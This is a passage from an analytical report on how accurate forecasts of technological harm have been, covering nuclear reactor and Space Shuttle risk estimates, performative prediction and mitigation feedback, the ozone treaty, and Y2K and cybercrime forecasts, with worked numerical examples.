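Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

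p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in a 1983 paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* If none of 300 patients has a certain side effect, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 100.

No cyberattack has killed thousands of people or halted a national economy in the 35 years since 1991. The 95% upper bound on the yearly rate is therefore 3/35, or about 8.6%. The next table shows how likely 35 years without such an attack would be at different rates.

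| Yearly chance of catastrophe | Chance of 35 quiet years |
|---|---|
| 1% | 70% |
| 5% | 17% |
| 10% | 2.5% |
| 20% | 0.04% |

Lawson's evidence shows that forecasters who said throughout this period that a catastrophe was imminent, meaning a chance of 20% a year or more, were almost certainly wrong. But the record is what someone who forecast a 1% chance a year would have expected, so a rare disaster remains possible.

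That possibility greatly affects a forecast of total harm. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion (an invented figure), the expected loss is $1 billion a year at an annual rate of 0.1% and $86 billion a year at 8.6%, and 35 years without a catastrophe are not enough to distinguish between the two rates.

The bound also assumes a constant rate. Computers controlled much less in 1991 than they do now, so the early years are weak evidence about 2026. If only the last ten years resemble the present, the upper bound rises to about 26% a year. The rule of three, which is less accurate for large rates, gives 30%.

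### How the Reactor Safety Study reached its estimate

Nuclear engineers had the same problem in the early 1970s. Power reactors had run for too few years to show how often one would melt down. To establish from operating records alone that the rate was below 1 in 20,000 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year), engineers would have needed 60,000 reactor-years without a meltdown. The world's power reactors have so far accumulated only about 20,000.

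The US government's Reactor Safety Study, also known as WASH-1400, instead calculated the rate of meltdowns from the failure rates of parts. Norman Rasmussen, a professor at MIT, led the work, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published it in October 1975. His team studied two US plants in detail, one for each of the main American reactor designs.

The team first listed events that could start an accident, such as a burst cooling pipe. For each one it drew an event tree, a diagram that branches according to whether each safety system works. After a pipe bursts, for example, the tree branches on whether there is electric power and, if there is, on whether the emergency cooling starts. The team then used fault trees to trace each system's failure back to possible causes, such as a stuck valve, a broken pump or an operator's mistake. It took failure rates for these from industrial, military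 and nuclear records. It multiplied the probabilities along each branch to get the frequency of that accident, then added up the frequencies of all the branches that ended in a melted core to get the total.

In an invented example, a pipe bursts once in 1,000 reactor-years. Two backup pumps can each cool the core, and each fails to start one time in 100. If the pumps fail independently, the core melts once in 10 million reactor-years:

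1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000,000

Now suppose that one time in 1,000 a single fault, such as a flooded electrical room, disables both pumps. That adds 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one melted core per million reactor-years, and makes the total eleven times as high. The result depends heavily on finding these shared causes. Rasmussen's team tried to allow for them, but nobody could be sure they had all been listed. In March 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, using a candle to look for air leaks, had started a fire that burned cables and disabled many safety systems at once.

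The study's central estimate was one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, with an upper bound of one in about 3,300. In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis approved of the general method but thought the uncertainty ranges were "greatly understated". It could not tell whether the central estimate was too high or too low. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary. Two months later a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

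### Counting core melts

The United States had 60 to 70 power reactors at the time, so the study's central estimate implied only about a 1% chance of a core melt between its publication and the Three Mile Island accident. A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded in 1986, and three reactors melted down at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011.

How far these accidents contradict the study depends on which ones count. The table uses rounded totals for operating experience up to 2026.

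| Count | Core melts | Reactor-years | Rate | Log error of the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US reactors only | 1 | 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | −0.60 |
| World, with Fukushima as one accident | 3 | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 | −0.48 |
| World, with Fukushima as three core melts | 5 | 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 | −0.70 |
| World, adding four smaller partial melts | 9 | 20,000 | 1 in 2,200 | −0.95 |

The study covered only US designs, so Chernobyl, a Soviet design that US regulators would not have licensed, is arguably not a fair test of it. The US record alone contains one core melt in 5,000 reactor-years. That is too little evidence to judge the study by, because it is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 900 per reactor-year.

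Fukushima is the hardest case to count. Although the study forecast core melts per reactor, Fukushima's three melts are closer to one event for testing the forecast, because one tsunami flooded the backup generators of all three reactors. If the study's rate had been right for the whole world, we would expect one accident by now on average, with an 8% chance of three or more. The estimate was probably too low, but bad luck could also explain the result.

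The last row adds partial melts at Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966, Chapelcross in Scotland in 1967, and Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980. Each damaged a small part of the core in an older or unusual reactor. Three of the four also happened before the study appeared, so those three are evidence about the rate but cannot test the forecast.

The study's estimate was therefore three to five times too low on the most reasonable counts, which puts the actual record within the study's stated upper bound. The study was also right about the sources of the danger, which was more useful than the total. Before 1975 engineers had worried mainly about large pipes bursting, but the study found that small leaks, minor equipment failures and operators' mistakes contributed more to the danger. At Three Mile Island a small valve stuck open, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the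 emergency cooling.

A later estimate erred in the opposite direction. In 1982 Joseph Minarick and Christopher Kukielka used records of near misses at US plants between 1969 and 1979 to estimate the rate of severe core damage at between 1 in 590 and 1 in 220 reactor-years. US reactors have since run for about 4,600 reactor-years without another core melt, when even the lower rate would predict about eight. By the rule of three, the rate after 1979 was probably below 1 in 1,500. Improvements after Three Mile Island may explain much of the difference, so the estimate could have been closer to the truth for the 1970s.

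Even a perfect forecast of the number of core melts would not have predicted their total cost. Cleaning up Three Mile Island cost about $1 billion. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated that Fukushima would cost ¥21.5 trillion (nearly $190 billion at the time), including compensation and decontamination. Fukushima therefore accounts for almost all of the two accidents' combined cost.

### The Space Shuttle

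Shuttle managers made a much larger error. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the shuttle Challenger, which broke up after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. In an appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from managers. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

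He compared this with the record of other rockets. Solid-fuel rockets had failed in 121 of nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Without early designs the rate was perhaps 1 in 50, and he thought careful inspection might lower it to 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that those rockets carried no crew, and that a crewed vehicle's chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could find no calculation behind this claim, only the belief that NASA would take enough care.

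The Shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011. NASA lost Challenger on the 25th flight and Columbia on the 113th, in February 2003, so 1 flight in 67.5 ended in the loss of a Shuttle. Near the end of the programme, NASA's analysts recalculated the risk of earlier flights using what they had learned about the Shuttle's faults. They estimated it at about 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and about 1 in 90 for the last ones.

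| Estimate | Log error against the full record | Log error against NASA's figure for early flights |
|---|---|---|
| Managers: 1 in 100,000 | −3.17 | −4.05 |
| Engineers: 1 in 100 | −0.17 | −1.05 |

The engineers' estimate was close to the average loss rate for the whole programme, but it also seems to have been far too optimistic about the early flights. The managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 is almost impossible to reconcile with the record, because it implies only about a one-in-a-million chance of two or more losses in 135 flights. With the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, that chance is 39%.

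Before Challenger, the flight record was too short to settle the argument. Feynman compared relying on past successes to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is "little comfort for the next". After 24 safe flights, the rule of three put an upper bound of 1 in 8 on the risk of losing a shuttle per flight. If NASA's later estimate of 1 in 9 is right, there was still a 35% chance that the first nine crews would all return safely. To support the managers' figure from the flight record alone, NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss.

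A single disaster is much stronger evidence than a long run of successes. The Shuttle's 24 safe flights favoured the managers' estimate of the risk over the engineers' by only about 1.3 to 1, but the loss on the 25th favoured the engineers' estimate by 1,000 to 1, because they had judged a loss 1,000 times as likely.

Engineers had evidence of the danger before that loss. On several earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets, and one of these joints failed on Challenger. Each damaged seal was a partial failure, so the inspection records contained much more information about the risk than the count of safe landings did. Pieces of insulating foam had likewise struck shuttles many times before one fatally damaged Columbia's wing. By then NASA had flown 87 missions in a row without losing a crew, but that record alone supported only the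 claim that the risk per mission was below about 1 in 29.

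## How a warning changes the harm it predicts

Forecasting a harm often changes it, because people who believe a warning may repair their systems, make backup plans or stay out of danger. This effect, called mitigation feedback, violates the rule of three's assumption that forecasting a disaster does not change its chance of happening. It can make a correct warning look exaggerated and tempt forecasters to publish numbers that score well but protect people less.

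### Self-defeating prophecies

In 1936 the American sociologist Robert Merton described how a prediction can make itself less likely to come true, using the example of Karl Marx's prediction that wealth would become more concentrated and workers poorer. Socialists who spread the prediction helped workers to form trade unions, and the unions' bargaining slowed the trend Marx had predicted. Sociologists now call this a self-defeating prophecy. In 1948 Merton described the opposite, a self-fulfilling prophecy, such as when a false rumour that a bank is failing leads customers to withdraw their money until it fails.

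Warnings about Y2K could have both reduced harm and caused it. In their report for the Commerce Department, Brown and Campbell wrote that Y2K no longer seemed to threaten the economy, mainly because wide public knowledge of the problem had created an incentive to make repairs. They added that public scrutiny had made firms spend more on those repairs. But they also warned that worried people might suddenly want extra cash or household goods, which could disrupt banks and shops even though they had prepared.

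In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any economic forecast with enough authority would change what businesses did and so make itself wrong, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction*. If he was right, a published forecast of harm that people took seriously could be accurate only by luck.

### A model of the effect

In this invented example, the unmitigated harm is 100, in any unit. When a forecaster publishes a forecast F, people prevent the share F/(F + 100) of the harm, so larger forecasts prompt more mitigation. The harm that remains is:

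harm = 100 × (1 − F/(F + 100)) = 10,000/(F + 100)

Suppose a forecaster correctly predicts 100 units of harm if no warning is published. If she publishes that forecast and people respond by preventing half the harm, only 50 units occur. Her forecast then looks twice as high as it should have been, although it correctly stated the harm that would have occurred without the warning.

Suppose she wants her next forecast to come true. Publishing 50, the harm that occurred last time, will not work, because people will do less in response to the smaller number and the harm will rise to 66.7. She needs a forecast that equals the harm it leads to:

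F = 10,000/(F + 100)

F² + 100F − 10,000 = 0

F ≈ 61.8

Publishing 61.8 gives her a perfect score, but people suffer 11.8 more units of harm than if she had published 100.

### When a public forecast can come true

In response to Morgenstern, two papers from 1954 showed that a forecast like 61.8 exists under fairly weak conditions. Herbert Simon studied election forecasts, which can draw voters towards the expected winner or the underdog. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani studied prices and distinguished private predictions, which change nothing because nobody else sees them, from public ones.

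Their argument also applies to the model. A forecast of zero is too low, because the harm is then 100, and a forecast of 100 is too high, because the harm is then 50. If the harm changes smoothly as the forecast rises from zero to 100, some forecast in between must equal the harm that follows it.

The argument fails if the response changes abruptly as the forecast rises. Suppose a government orders an evacuation only when the forecast is at least 70, and the evacuation cuts the harm from 100 to 20. Any forecast below 70 leads to a harm of 100, and any other forecast leads to a harm of 20, so no forecast can be correct. Officials often use thresholds like this. School counsellors, for example, may give extra help only to pupils whose predicted chance of success is below a fixed level.

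In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proved that a forecaster can be right on average even then, if she chooses between forecasts at random. In the evacuation example, she would publish a number just under 70 five times out of eight and 70 the other three times. The harm would average 70, matching her forecasts, but each forecast would be wrong by 30 or 50. Perdomo also showed that an algorithm can find such forecasts from experience, without knowing beforehand how people respond.

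These forecasts can be accurate on average and still useless. In Perdomo's example, the chance of an event follows the published probability but is always about one percentage point closer to 50%. A forecaster who stays near 50% is right on average, but her Brier score is about 0.25, no better than a coin toss. If she published 0% or 100%, she would make the outcome almost certain and improve her score to 0.01. When the event is a disaster, a forecast of 100% would make it happen 99% of the time and score as well as a forecast of 0%.

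### Learning from data that forecasts have changed

In 2020 Perdomo and three colleagues founded a field called performative prediction, which studies machine-learning models whose predictions change the data they later learn from. For example, a traffic service that predicts a clear road sends drivers there, and the road fills up. According to the 2026 survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, researchers in the field usually try to find models that work well on the data they produce.

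The standard remedy for changing data is to retrain the model, which in the harm example means publishing last year's harm as this year's forecast. Starting from 100, the forecasts go to 50, 66.7, 60, 62.5 and 61.5, and then settle at 61.8. They alternate above and below 61.8, and near the end each is about 38% as far from it as the one before. Perdomo and his colleagues proved that retraining settles in this way if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the measure of error is well behaved. If people reacted more strongly, the forecasts might keep swinging between high and low.

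A forecast is "performatively stable" if the data it produces give no reason to change it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such points to echo chambers. The forecaster who publishes 61.8 will see a harm of 61.8 year after year, and she can't tell from her records that a higher number would have protected more people.

### Accuracy and usefulness

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish between improving a prediction by learning more about the world as it is and improving it by steering the world towards outcomes that suit the forecaster. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) similarly separates the need for accuracy from the wish to influence what happens. For instance, someone who predicts a patient's illness early usually hopes to prevent it.

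If reducing harm were the only aim, the forecaster in the model should publish the largest number people will believe. But mitigation costs money, and the next table assumes that people spend a quarter of the forecast on it.

| Published forecast | Harm | Log error | Spending on mitigation | Harm plus spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | Undefined | 0 | 100 |
| 50 | 66.7 | −0.12 | 12.5 | 79.2 |
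| 61.8 | 61.8 | 0 | 15.5 | 77.3 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.30 | 25 | 75 |
| 200 | 33.3 | 0.78 | 50 | 83.3 |
| 300 | 25 | 1.08 | 75 | 100 |

The honest forecast of 100 gives the lowest total, and tripling it leaves people as badly off as no forecast would. But the honest forecast is best here only because mitigation costs a quarter of the forecast.

If people spent only a tenth of the forecast on mitigation, publishing a forecast of about 216 would minimize the total at 53, compared with 60 for the honest forecast. Exaggeration can therefore do good when mitigation is cheap, but only while people believe the forecaster. It also takes the choice of how much to spend away from those who pay. They could choose the right amount of mitigation themselves if they knew both the unmitigated harm and the price of preventing it.

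### Separating mitigation from overstatement

When a forecast of 100 precedes a harm of 50, the log error has two parts:

log(forecast/harm) = log(forecast/unmitigated harm) + log(unmitigated harm/harm)

The ratio of forecast to unmitigated harm measures overstatement, and the ratio of unmitigated harm to actual harm measures mitigation. If the unmitigated harm was 100, mitigation explains the whole error of 0.30. If it was 50, overstatement explains all of it. If it was 71, each explains half. The actual harm is 50 in all three cases, so we cannot tell from it which explanation is right.

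Even when the amount of mitigation is known, it may not be feedback from the forecast, since a bank that finds its own date faults will repair them whether or not anyone publishes one. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats a prediction as an intervention, like a drug. The harm observed after a forecast doesn't show how much would have occurred without it, just as a patient's recovery doesn't show what would have happened without the drug.

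Comparing places that mitigated to different degrees can help estimate the harm that would have occurred without mitigation. Suppose two similar towns each face a forecast harm of 100. One prevents 80% of its harm and suffers 10, while the other prevents 20% and suffers 40. Both results imply an unmitigated harm of 50, so the forecast was twice too high. The method works only if the towns have similar exposure, which is why the Y2K comparison between countries was hard to interpret.

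Engineers can also measure the failure rate by testing a random sample of machines before anyone repairs them. If a forecast assumes that 20 in 1,000 machines will fail, and 2 in 1,000 fail in the test, the assumed rate was ten times too high, regardless of how many machines are repaired later. The test cannot show how much each failure would have cost.

A forecaster who states her assumptions does not have to choose between accuracy and usefulness. In the model, she could publish a harm of 100 without new mitigation and 50 with the mitigation she expects. Both forecasts would be correct if people act on the 100, but if they act on the 50, the harm will be 66.7. Only the forecast whose assumptions came true can be checked against the outcome.

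### The ozone layer

Scientists can estimate the unmitigated harm unusually well for the ozone layer, which blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet (UV) light. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy ozone. Researchers discovered a large seasonal hole over Antarctica in the mid-1980s. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty limiting these gases, in response to measured damage as well as forecasts. Chlorine from the gases peaked in the lower atmosphere in 1993 and has declined since.

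To estimate how much ozone loss the Montreal Protocol prevented, researchers run a computer model of the atmosphere twice, once with the actual levels of ozone-depleting gases and once with levels that keep rising, which they call the "world avoided". *What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) assumed growth of 3% a year, and in its simulation the world lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065.

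In *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol*, Chipperfield, Dhomse and colleagues (2015) estimated the harm the treaty had already prevented, using each year's real weather so they could compare particular seasons. In spring 2011, Arctic ozone fell to about 230 Dobson units (the standard measure of ozone overhead), just above the 220-unit threshold for an ozone hole. Without the treaty it would have fallen below 120. The Antarctic hole would have been about 40% larger by 2013, and sunburning UV would have been 8–12% stronger in the populated parts of Australia and New Zealand. They also cite a very rough estimate that the treaty will have prevented 2 million cases of skin cancer by 2030.

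Ground measurements support the simulations that include the treaty. In *Success of Montreal Protocol Demonstrated by Comparing High-Quality UV Measurements*, McKenzie, Bernhard and colleagues (2019) found that peak UV had stayed roughly constant for about 20 years at sites with clean air. Without the treaty, it would have risen by about 20% at middle latitudes since the early 1990s. According to the review *Stratospheric ozone, UV radiation, and climate interactions*, the measured trends matched the simulation with the treaty to within measurement error.

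Someone who correctly forecast a 20% rise without a treaty would therefore seem to have predicted a problem that never came. The evidence for that forecast is indirect, because nobody can measure what would have happened without the treaty. But the chemistry is well understood, and the same kind of model reproduces the conditions that people can measure. No comparable model existed for the economic damage from Y2K.

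The results for later decades are less certain. The assumed 3% growth was slower than the 3.7–4% of the 1970s and 1980s, so it is reasonable for the early years. But Chipperfield and colleagues thought it quite unlikely that emissions would have grown unchecked for decades while the damage mounted. The 67% loss by 2065 is an estimate of unmitigated harm, and is probably larger than the loss would have been if governments had merely failed to sign in 1987.

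The same caution applies to estimates of the treaty's effect on the climate. *The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink* (2021) estimates that, without the treaty, plants and soils would have stored less carbon, which could have added 0.5–1.0°C of warming by the end of this century. Lancaster University's *Scientists reveal how landmark CFC ban gave planet fighting chance* puts the total extra warming at 2.5°C, including the warming caused by the gases themselves.

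A single year's ozone hole is a poor test of the treaty. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to the UN's weather agency (WMO, 2026). The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, at 10.5 million square miles, but the long-term recovery remained on track (ABC News, *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, 2026).

### When mitigation creates new harm

Security measures differ from the CFC treaty because criminals look for ways around them. British banks introduced payment cards with chips and PINs in the mid-2000s, which made stolen and copied cards harder to use in shops. Fraudsters moved to telephone and internet purchases, where nobody checked the chip. The banking industry reported that losses from such purchases rose from about £151 million in 2004 to £328 million in 2008. Total card fraud fell at first, but by 2008 it was higher than in 2004. Growth in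 online shopping explains part of the rise.

Adaptation also misleads anyone estimating the unmitigated harm from the harm that occurred. Suppose defenders prevent 50 of 100 units of harm, but attackers regain 20 by changing methods, so 70 units occur. An analyst who knows only that the defences stopped half of the original attacks would double the 70 and put the unmitigated harm at 140 instead of 100.

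Protection can also encourage people to take more risks. A levee keeps out ordinary floods, so people build houses behind it, and a flood that overtops it does more damage. Brown and Campbell saw a similar danger that government help with Y2K might lead firms to neglect their own repairs. Officials tried to avoid this by insisting that each organisation was responsible for its own systems.

Researchers disagree about the size of this effect. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that US car-safety rules had not reduced road deaths, because drivers responded by taking more risks. But Alma Cohen and Liran Einav studied seat-belt laws in 2003 and found that belts saved lives, with no significant evidence that drivers became more reckless. Forecasters should allow for some extra risk-taking without assuming that it cancels the benefit.

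### The preparedness paradox and false alarms

When preparation works, people may conclude that the danger was never serious, which is known as the preparedness paradox. In 2022, for example, the US commentator Matt Walsh suggested that the ozone hole and acid rain had never been worth worrying about, since people had stopped discussing them.

Voters give politicians little reason to prepare for disasters. In a 2009 study, Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared disaster spending in US counties with presidential votes. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending but not for preparedness spending, although the researchers estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage. This fits the paradox, but voters may not have noticed the preparedness spending.

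In the model, the paradox could increase harm. After a forecast of 100 and a harm of 50, people might treat the next forecast of 100 as if it were 50. They would then do less, and the harm would rise to 66.7. If they kept discounting each forecast by the previous year's result, the harm would settle at 61.8, the same level as when a forecaster keeps trying to make the forecasts accurate.

Real false alarms, where there was little danger to begin with, can also weaken later responses. In a 2009 study of US tornadoes, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found more deaths where a larger share of past warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share was associated with 12–29% more expected deaths. The places may have differed in other ways, but the researchers controlled for several, including the storms' strength.

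The evidence from hurricane evacuations is more reassuring. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed South Carolina residents after two hurricanes in 1996 threatened the state but came ashore in North Carolina. The first false alarm had little influence on whether people evacuated the second time. Residents can follow a hurricane for days and see it change course, which may make a false alarm easier to forgive than when a tornado siren sounds and no tornado comes.

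In a 2015 laboratory experiment, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn tested how false alarms affect people's response to warnings. Participants decided whether to salt a town's roads, using advice that sometimes warned of frost that never came. Very high and very low rates of false alarms both led to worse decisions, while a slight reduction in false alarms made no significant difference. Participants followed the advice more often, and made better decisions, when the forecast also included the probability of frost.

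## Which errors recur and what causes them

Mitigation can explain much of the error in only a few of the forecasts examined so far. The table lists these forecasts. Cells are blank where scoring is impossible because the harm has no measured total, the forecast had no date, or the forecaster gave the probability of a single event.

| Forecast | Forecaster | Horizon | Outcome | Log error | Part mitigation might explain |
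|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y2K repairs worldwide: $300–600 billion | Gartner | Up to 4 years | $320–500 billion | −0.22 to 0.27 | Not applicable |
| Y2K repairs worldwide: $1.06 trillion | Software Productivity Research | 3 years | $320–500 billion | 0.33 to 0.52 | Not applicable |
| US federal Y2K repairs: over $7.5 billion | Senate committee | 1 year | $8.34 billion | −0.05 | Not applicable |
| Y2K damage worldwide: $1.1 trillion | Gogerty | 3 months | Probably under $10 billion | 2.04 or more | Up to about 1 |
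| Embedded chips that fail: 2–3% | Various experts | 1 year | 0.001%, from late tests | 3.3 to 3.5 | Little |
| Y2K recession: 70% chance | Yardeni | 18 months | No recession | | Unknown |
| Y2K litigation: up to $1 trillion | Lloyd's and others | 18 months | Not counted | | |
| Cybercrime in 2025: $10.5 trillion | Cybersecurity Ventures | 5 years | $100 billion to $1 trillion | 1.32 (1.02 to 2.02) | Little |
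| Business email fraud will fall | Clayton | No date | Doubled by 2022 | | None |
| Cyber catastrophe is imminent | US officials and others | No date | None in 35 years | | Unknown |
| Core melts: 1 in 20,000 reactor-years | Reactor Safety Study | 50 years | 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 6,700 | −0.70 to −0.48 | None |
| Severe core damage: 1 in 220 to 1 in 590 reactor-years | Minarick and Kukielka | Over 40 years | Probably below 1 in 1,500 | 0.41 or more | Much of it |
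| Shuttle losses: 1 in 100,000 flights | NASA managers | Whole programme | 1 in 67.5 | −3.17 | None |
| Shuttle losses: 1 in 100 flights | NASA engineers | Whole programme | 1 in 67.5 | −0.17 | None |

Mitigation cannot explain a forecast that was too low, because the harm would have been even greater without it.

Seven of the scored forecasts concern harm rather than repair spending. If each is given one value, their log errors average 0.46, which means they were typically about three times too high. Leaving out the NASA managers' estimate raises the average to 1.07, or about twelve times too high. Ignoring direction, the errors average 1.59, a factor of about 39.

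These seven forecasts cover only four technologies, and forecasts about the same technology share much of their evidence. Four technologies are too few to establish a general bias. The direction of error was not the same for all four, and even a match would occur by chance one time in eight if overestimates and underestimates were equally likely. The causes of the errors are more informative than the average error.

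### Counting repair costs as damage

People pay for repairs to avoid damage, so a large repair bill often goes with small damage. Software Productivity Research combined repair and damage costs in its $1.6 trillion Y2K estimate, and readers could easily mistake the total for a forecast of damage. *How much will Y2K cost you?* (Miklovic, April 1998) put Gartner's repair estimate of over $600 billion next to even higher estimates of legal costs.

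Repair bills also include purchases that have little to do with the fault. Anderson reports that during Cambridge University's survey, some departments asked to replace computers that others only planned to reset, and one department wanted a new microwave oven for its staff room. According to Thomas, some suppliers refused to certify equipment they knew had never contained a clock, which pushed customers to upgrade.

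This error is usually smaller than the others. For internet crime, adding response and defence costs to direct losses multiplies the total by only about 1.8.

### Using untested failure rates

Gartner's estimates for embedded chips suggest how the 2–3% failure rate could have been too high. Gartner expected fewer than 1 in 100,000 microcontrollers, the simple chips in refrigerators and door chimes, to fail, according to the NZ Herald. It expected at least 7% of more complex microprocessors to have temporary problems and 2% to have lasting ones. A Gartner analyst said more than 80% of silicon devices used microcontrollers, according to Tech Monitor. Anyone who applied the 2% rate to every device would therefore have predicted at least five times as many lasting failures as Gartner's estimates implied.

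The 0.001% rate from late 1999 equals Gartner's upper limit for simple chips. The early and late rates may therefore cover different mixes of devices. If so, the log error of 3.3 to 3.5 overstates the forecasters' mistake.

Forecasters also assumed that a device that failed a date test would stop working, though such a device can still do its job. A British government report, quoted by Thomas, said that about 15% of embedded systems in factories typically failed. Kraft found date problems in about three of its 832 controllers (0.4%), although one company cannot represent all factories. Similarly, an interviewee in CIO's *Was the Y2K Millennium Bug fear overblown?* recalled that most software needed no changes or only a simple workaround.

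NASA managers also used an untested rate, and theirs was far too low. Without test data, a forecaster's estimate depends heavily on what she already expects, so it can be too high or too low.

### Assuming that failures spread and last

The programmer Edward Yourdon popularised the idea that Y2K failures would accumulate across connected systems. eWeek's *Some Perspective 5 Years After Y2K*, an opinion column, illustrates his reasoning with one system that has a 10% chance of failing and another that has a 15% chance. If a business needs both, and they fail independently, its chance of trouble is:

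1 − (0.90 × 0.85) = 23.5%

But if either system can do the other's work, both must fail before the business stops:

0.10 × 0.15 = 1.5%

The same failure rates give answers that differ by a factor of 16, depending on whether the business has a substitute.

Karl Müller, a social scientist in Vienna, made this mistake and later examined it. He had expected failures in 2000 to cause further failures faster than people could replace the broken systems. His evidence included a US State Department report that put 88 countries at medium or high risk in at least one vital service. In *Y2k – "Seven Months After"* (2000), he acknowledged that not even the first round of knock-on failures had happened. Thomas gives two reasons, of which only the first is mitigation: the large companies at the centre of supply chains had made repairs, and systems depended on one another less than people had feared.

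Forecasters also overestimated how long failures would last. At the new year, systems that warn pilots of sudden wind changes failed at six US airports, but technicians restarted them all within just over two hours. A forecaster who predicted a two-week outage would overestimate the length of a two-hour one by a factor of 168.

Connected failures do happen, especially when many systems share one fault, as with the CrowdStrike update and the flooded generators at Fukushima.

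### Scaling up a few extreme answers

Surveys can produce large errors even when respondents have no motive to exaggerate. Florêncio and Herley describe a 1983 Federal Reserve survey in which one wrongly recorded answer added $1 trillion, or 10%, to estimated US household wealth. They also cite an experiment in which groups of people guessed six quantities. The average guess was too high for all six, by 59% to 1,365%, while the median was more accurate.

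Question wording can add to the error. Several cybercrime surveys appear to have based their totals on victims' estimates of what the thief had gained. In one US identity theft survey, the median estimate of the thief's gain was $500, but the median loss to the victim was zero.

A survey can reduce the problem by deliberately sampling the people who contribute most to the total. The Federal Reserve's wealth survey did this by adding 438 households from wealthy groups to a general sample of 3,824. Researchers measuring cybercrime would need a similar sample of the worst-hit victims, who are harder to identify in advance than the rich.

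### Leaving out slow and diffuse harms

Officials who warned of a sudden cyber catastrophe gave less attention to fraud. Yet US victims of internet crime reported losing $20.9 billion in 2025, about twice the White House's estimate of the worldwide damage from the NotPetya cyberattack. No single theft caused most of that loss, so officials had no one event to predict.

Slow or hidden harms also take longer to enter the records. The faulty screening tests in British hospitals, for example, went unnoticed at first, whereas people notice a power cut immediately. A forecaster who relies on documented losses will therefore tend to underestimate such harms, as the 2019 study of cybercrime did with ransomware.

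### Trusting the people who run the technology

NASA's managers needed the Shuttle to be safe enough to keep flying, and their estimate of the risk was almost 1,500 times too low. Their stake in the Shuttle doesn't fully explain the error, because NASA's engineers also worked on it and came much closer. The engineers had evidence of the danger, while the managers had no calculation to support their figure.

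Anderson saw a similar danger in banks. He thought long chains of command and wishful thinking often kept chief executives from learning of a software disaster until just before it struck. In December 1999 he reported rumours that a major British bank was misleading itself about Y2K. No major British bank collapsed, and companies' reports on their own repairs were broadly accurate.

Outside checks may have helped. According to Thomas, most audit firms had told clients by 1997 that they would approve accounts only with proof that critical systems could handle the year 2000. A company that exaggerated its readiness would also be found out on a fixed date.

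### Blame for failure and for overspending

Quiggin argues that officials had good personal reasons to spend too much on Y2K. An official who recommended fixing systems only after they failed would get little credit for saving money but could take the blame for any breakdown. Recommending full repairs carried very little risk, because if little went wrong, people would credit the repairs.

Suppose repairs cost $10 million and would prevent a 5% chance of a $50 million failure. The expected loss without repairs is $2.5 million, so the organisation should wait. But the manager who decides does not pay the $10 million and may lose her job if the system fails, so she has a reason to choose repairs and to cite the most alarming forecast she can find.

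Quiggin thinks the courts made this worse. US juries had little sympathy for organisations that ignored a known small risk, while nobody sued organisations for spending too much. He thinks this helps explain why alarm was greatest in English-speaking countries, where people rely more on lawsuits. But Anderson's sources told him that the British Treasury did not believe in the problem and would not let departments spend enough on it.

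Quiggin doubts that lobbying explains the alarm over Y2K. Consultants and suppliers profited from it, but he says they amplified an existing concern and did not lobby extensively for government programmes. He sees scepticism as a public good because everyone would have benefited from more of it, but only the sceptic would have borne the consequences of being wrong.

However, sellers can influence opinion without lobbying governments. Before Y2K, computer makers sponsored research claiming that an average firm could not survive long without its computers. Anderson writes that many of these papers looked academic and helped create a consensus that companies needed recovery plans. Thomas, who sold Y2K services, accepts that suppliers and consultants exaggerated the threat. He adds that some people exaggerated because they thought it necessary to get repairs started.

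Journalists also influenced which forecasts spread. Anderson's warnings in 1997 and 1998 received "massive coverage", but reporters found his later reassurance boring. Even if forecasters had been unbiased as a group, the public would have heard mostly from pessimists.

### Sellers, operators, governments and academics

Sellers of protection produced some of the largest overestimates, including the $10.5 trillion cybercrime forecast. But Gartner forecast Y2K repair spending accurately, using counts of lines of code, and publicly played down the Y2K danger in August 1999. Its 2007 phishing survey relied on people's answers and was inaccurate, putting the share of people who had been victims about ten times higher than estimates that did not use surveys.

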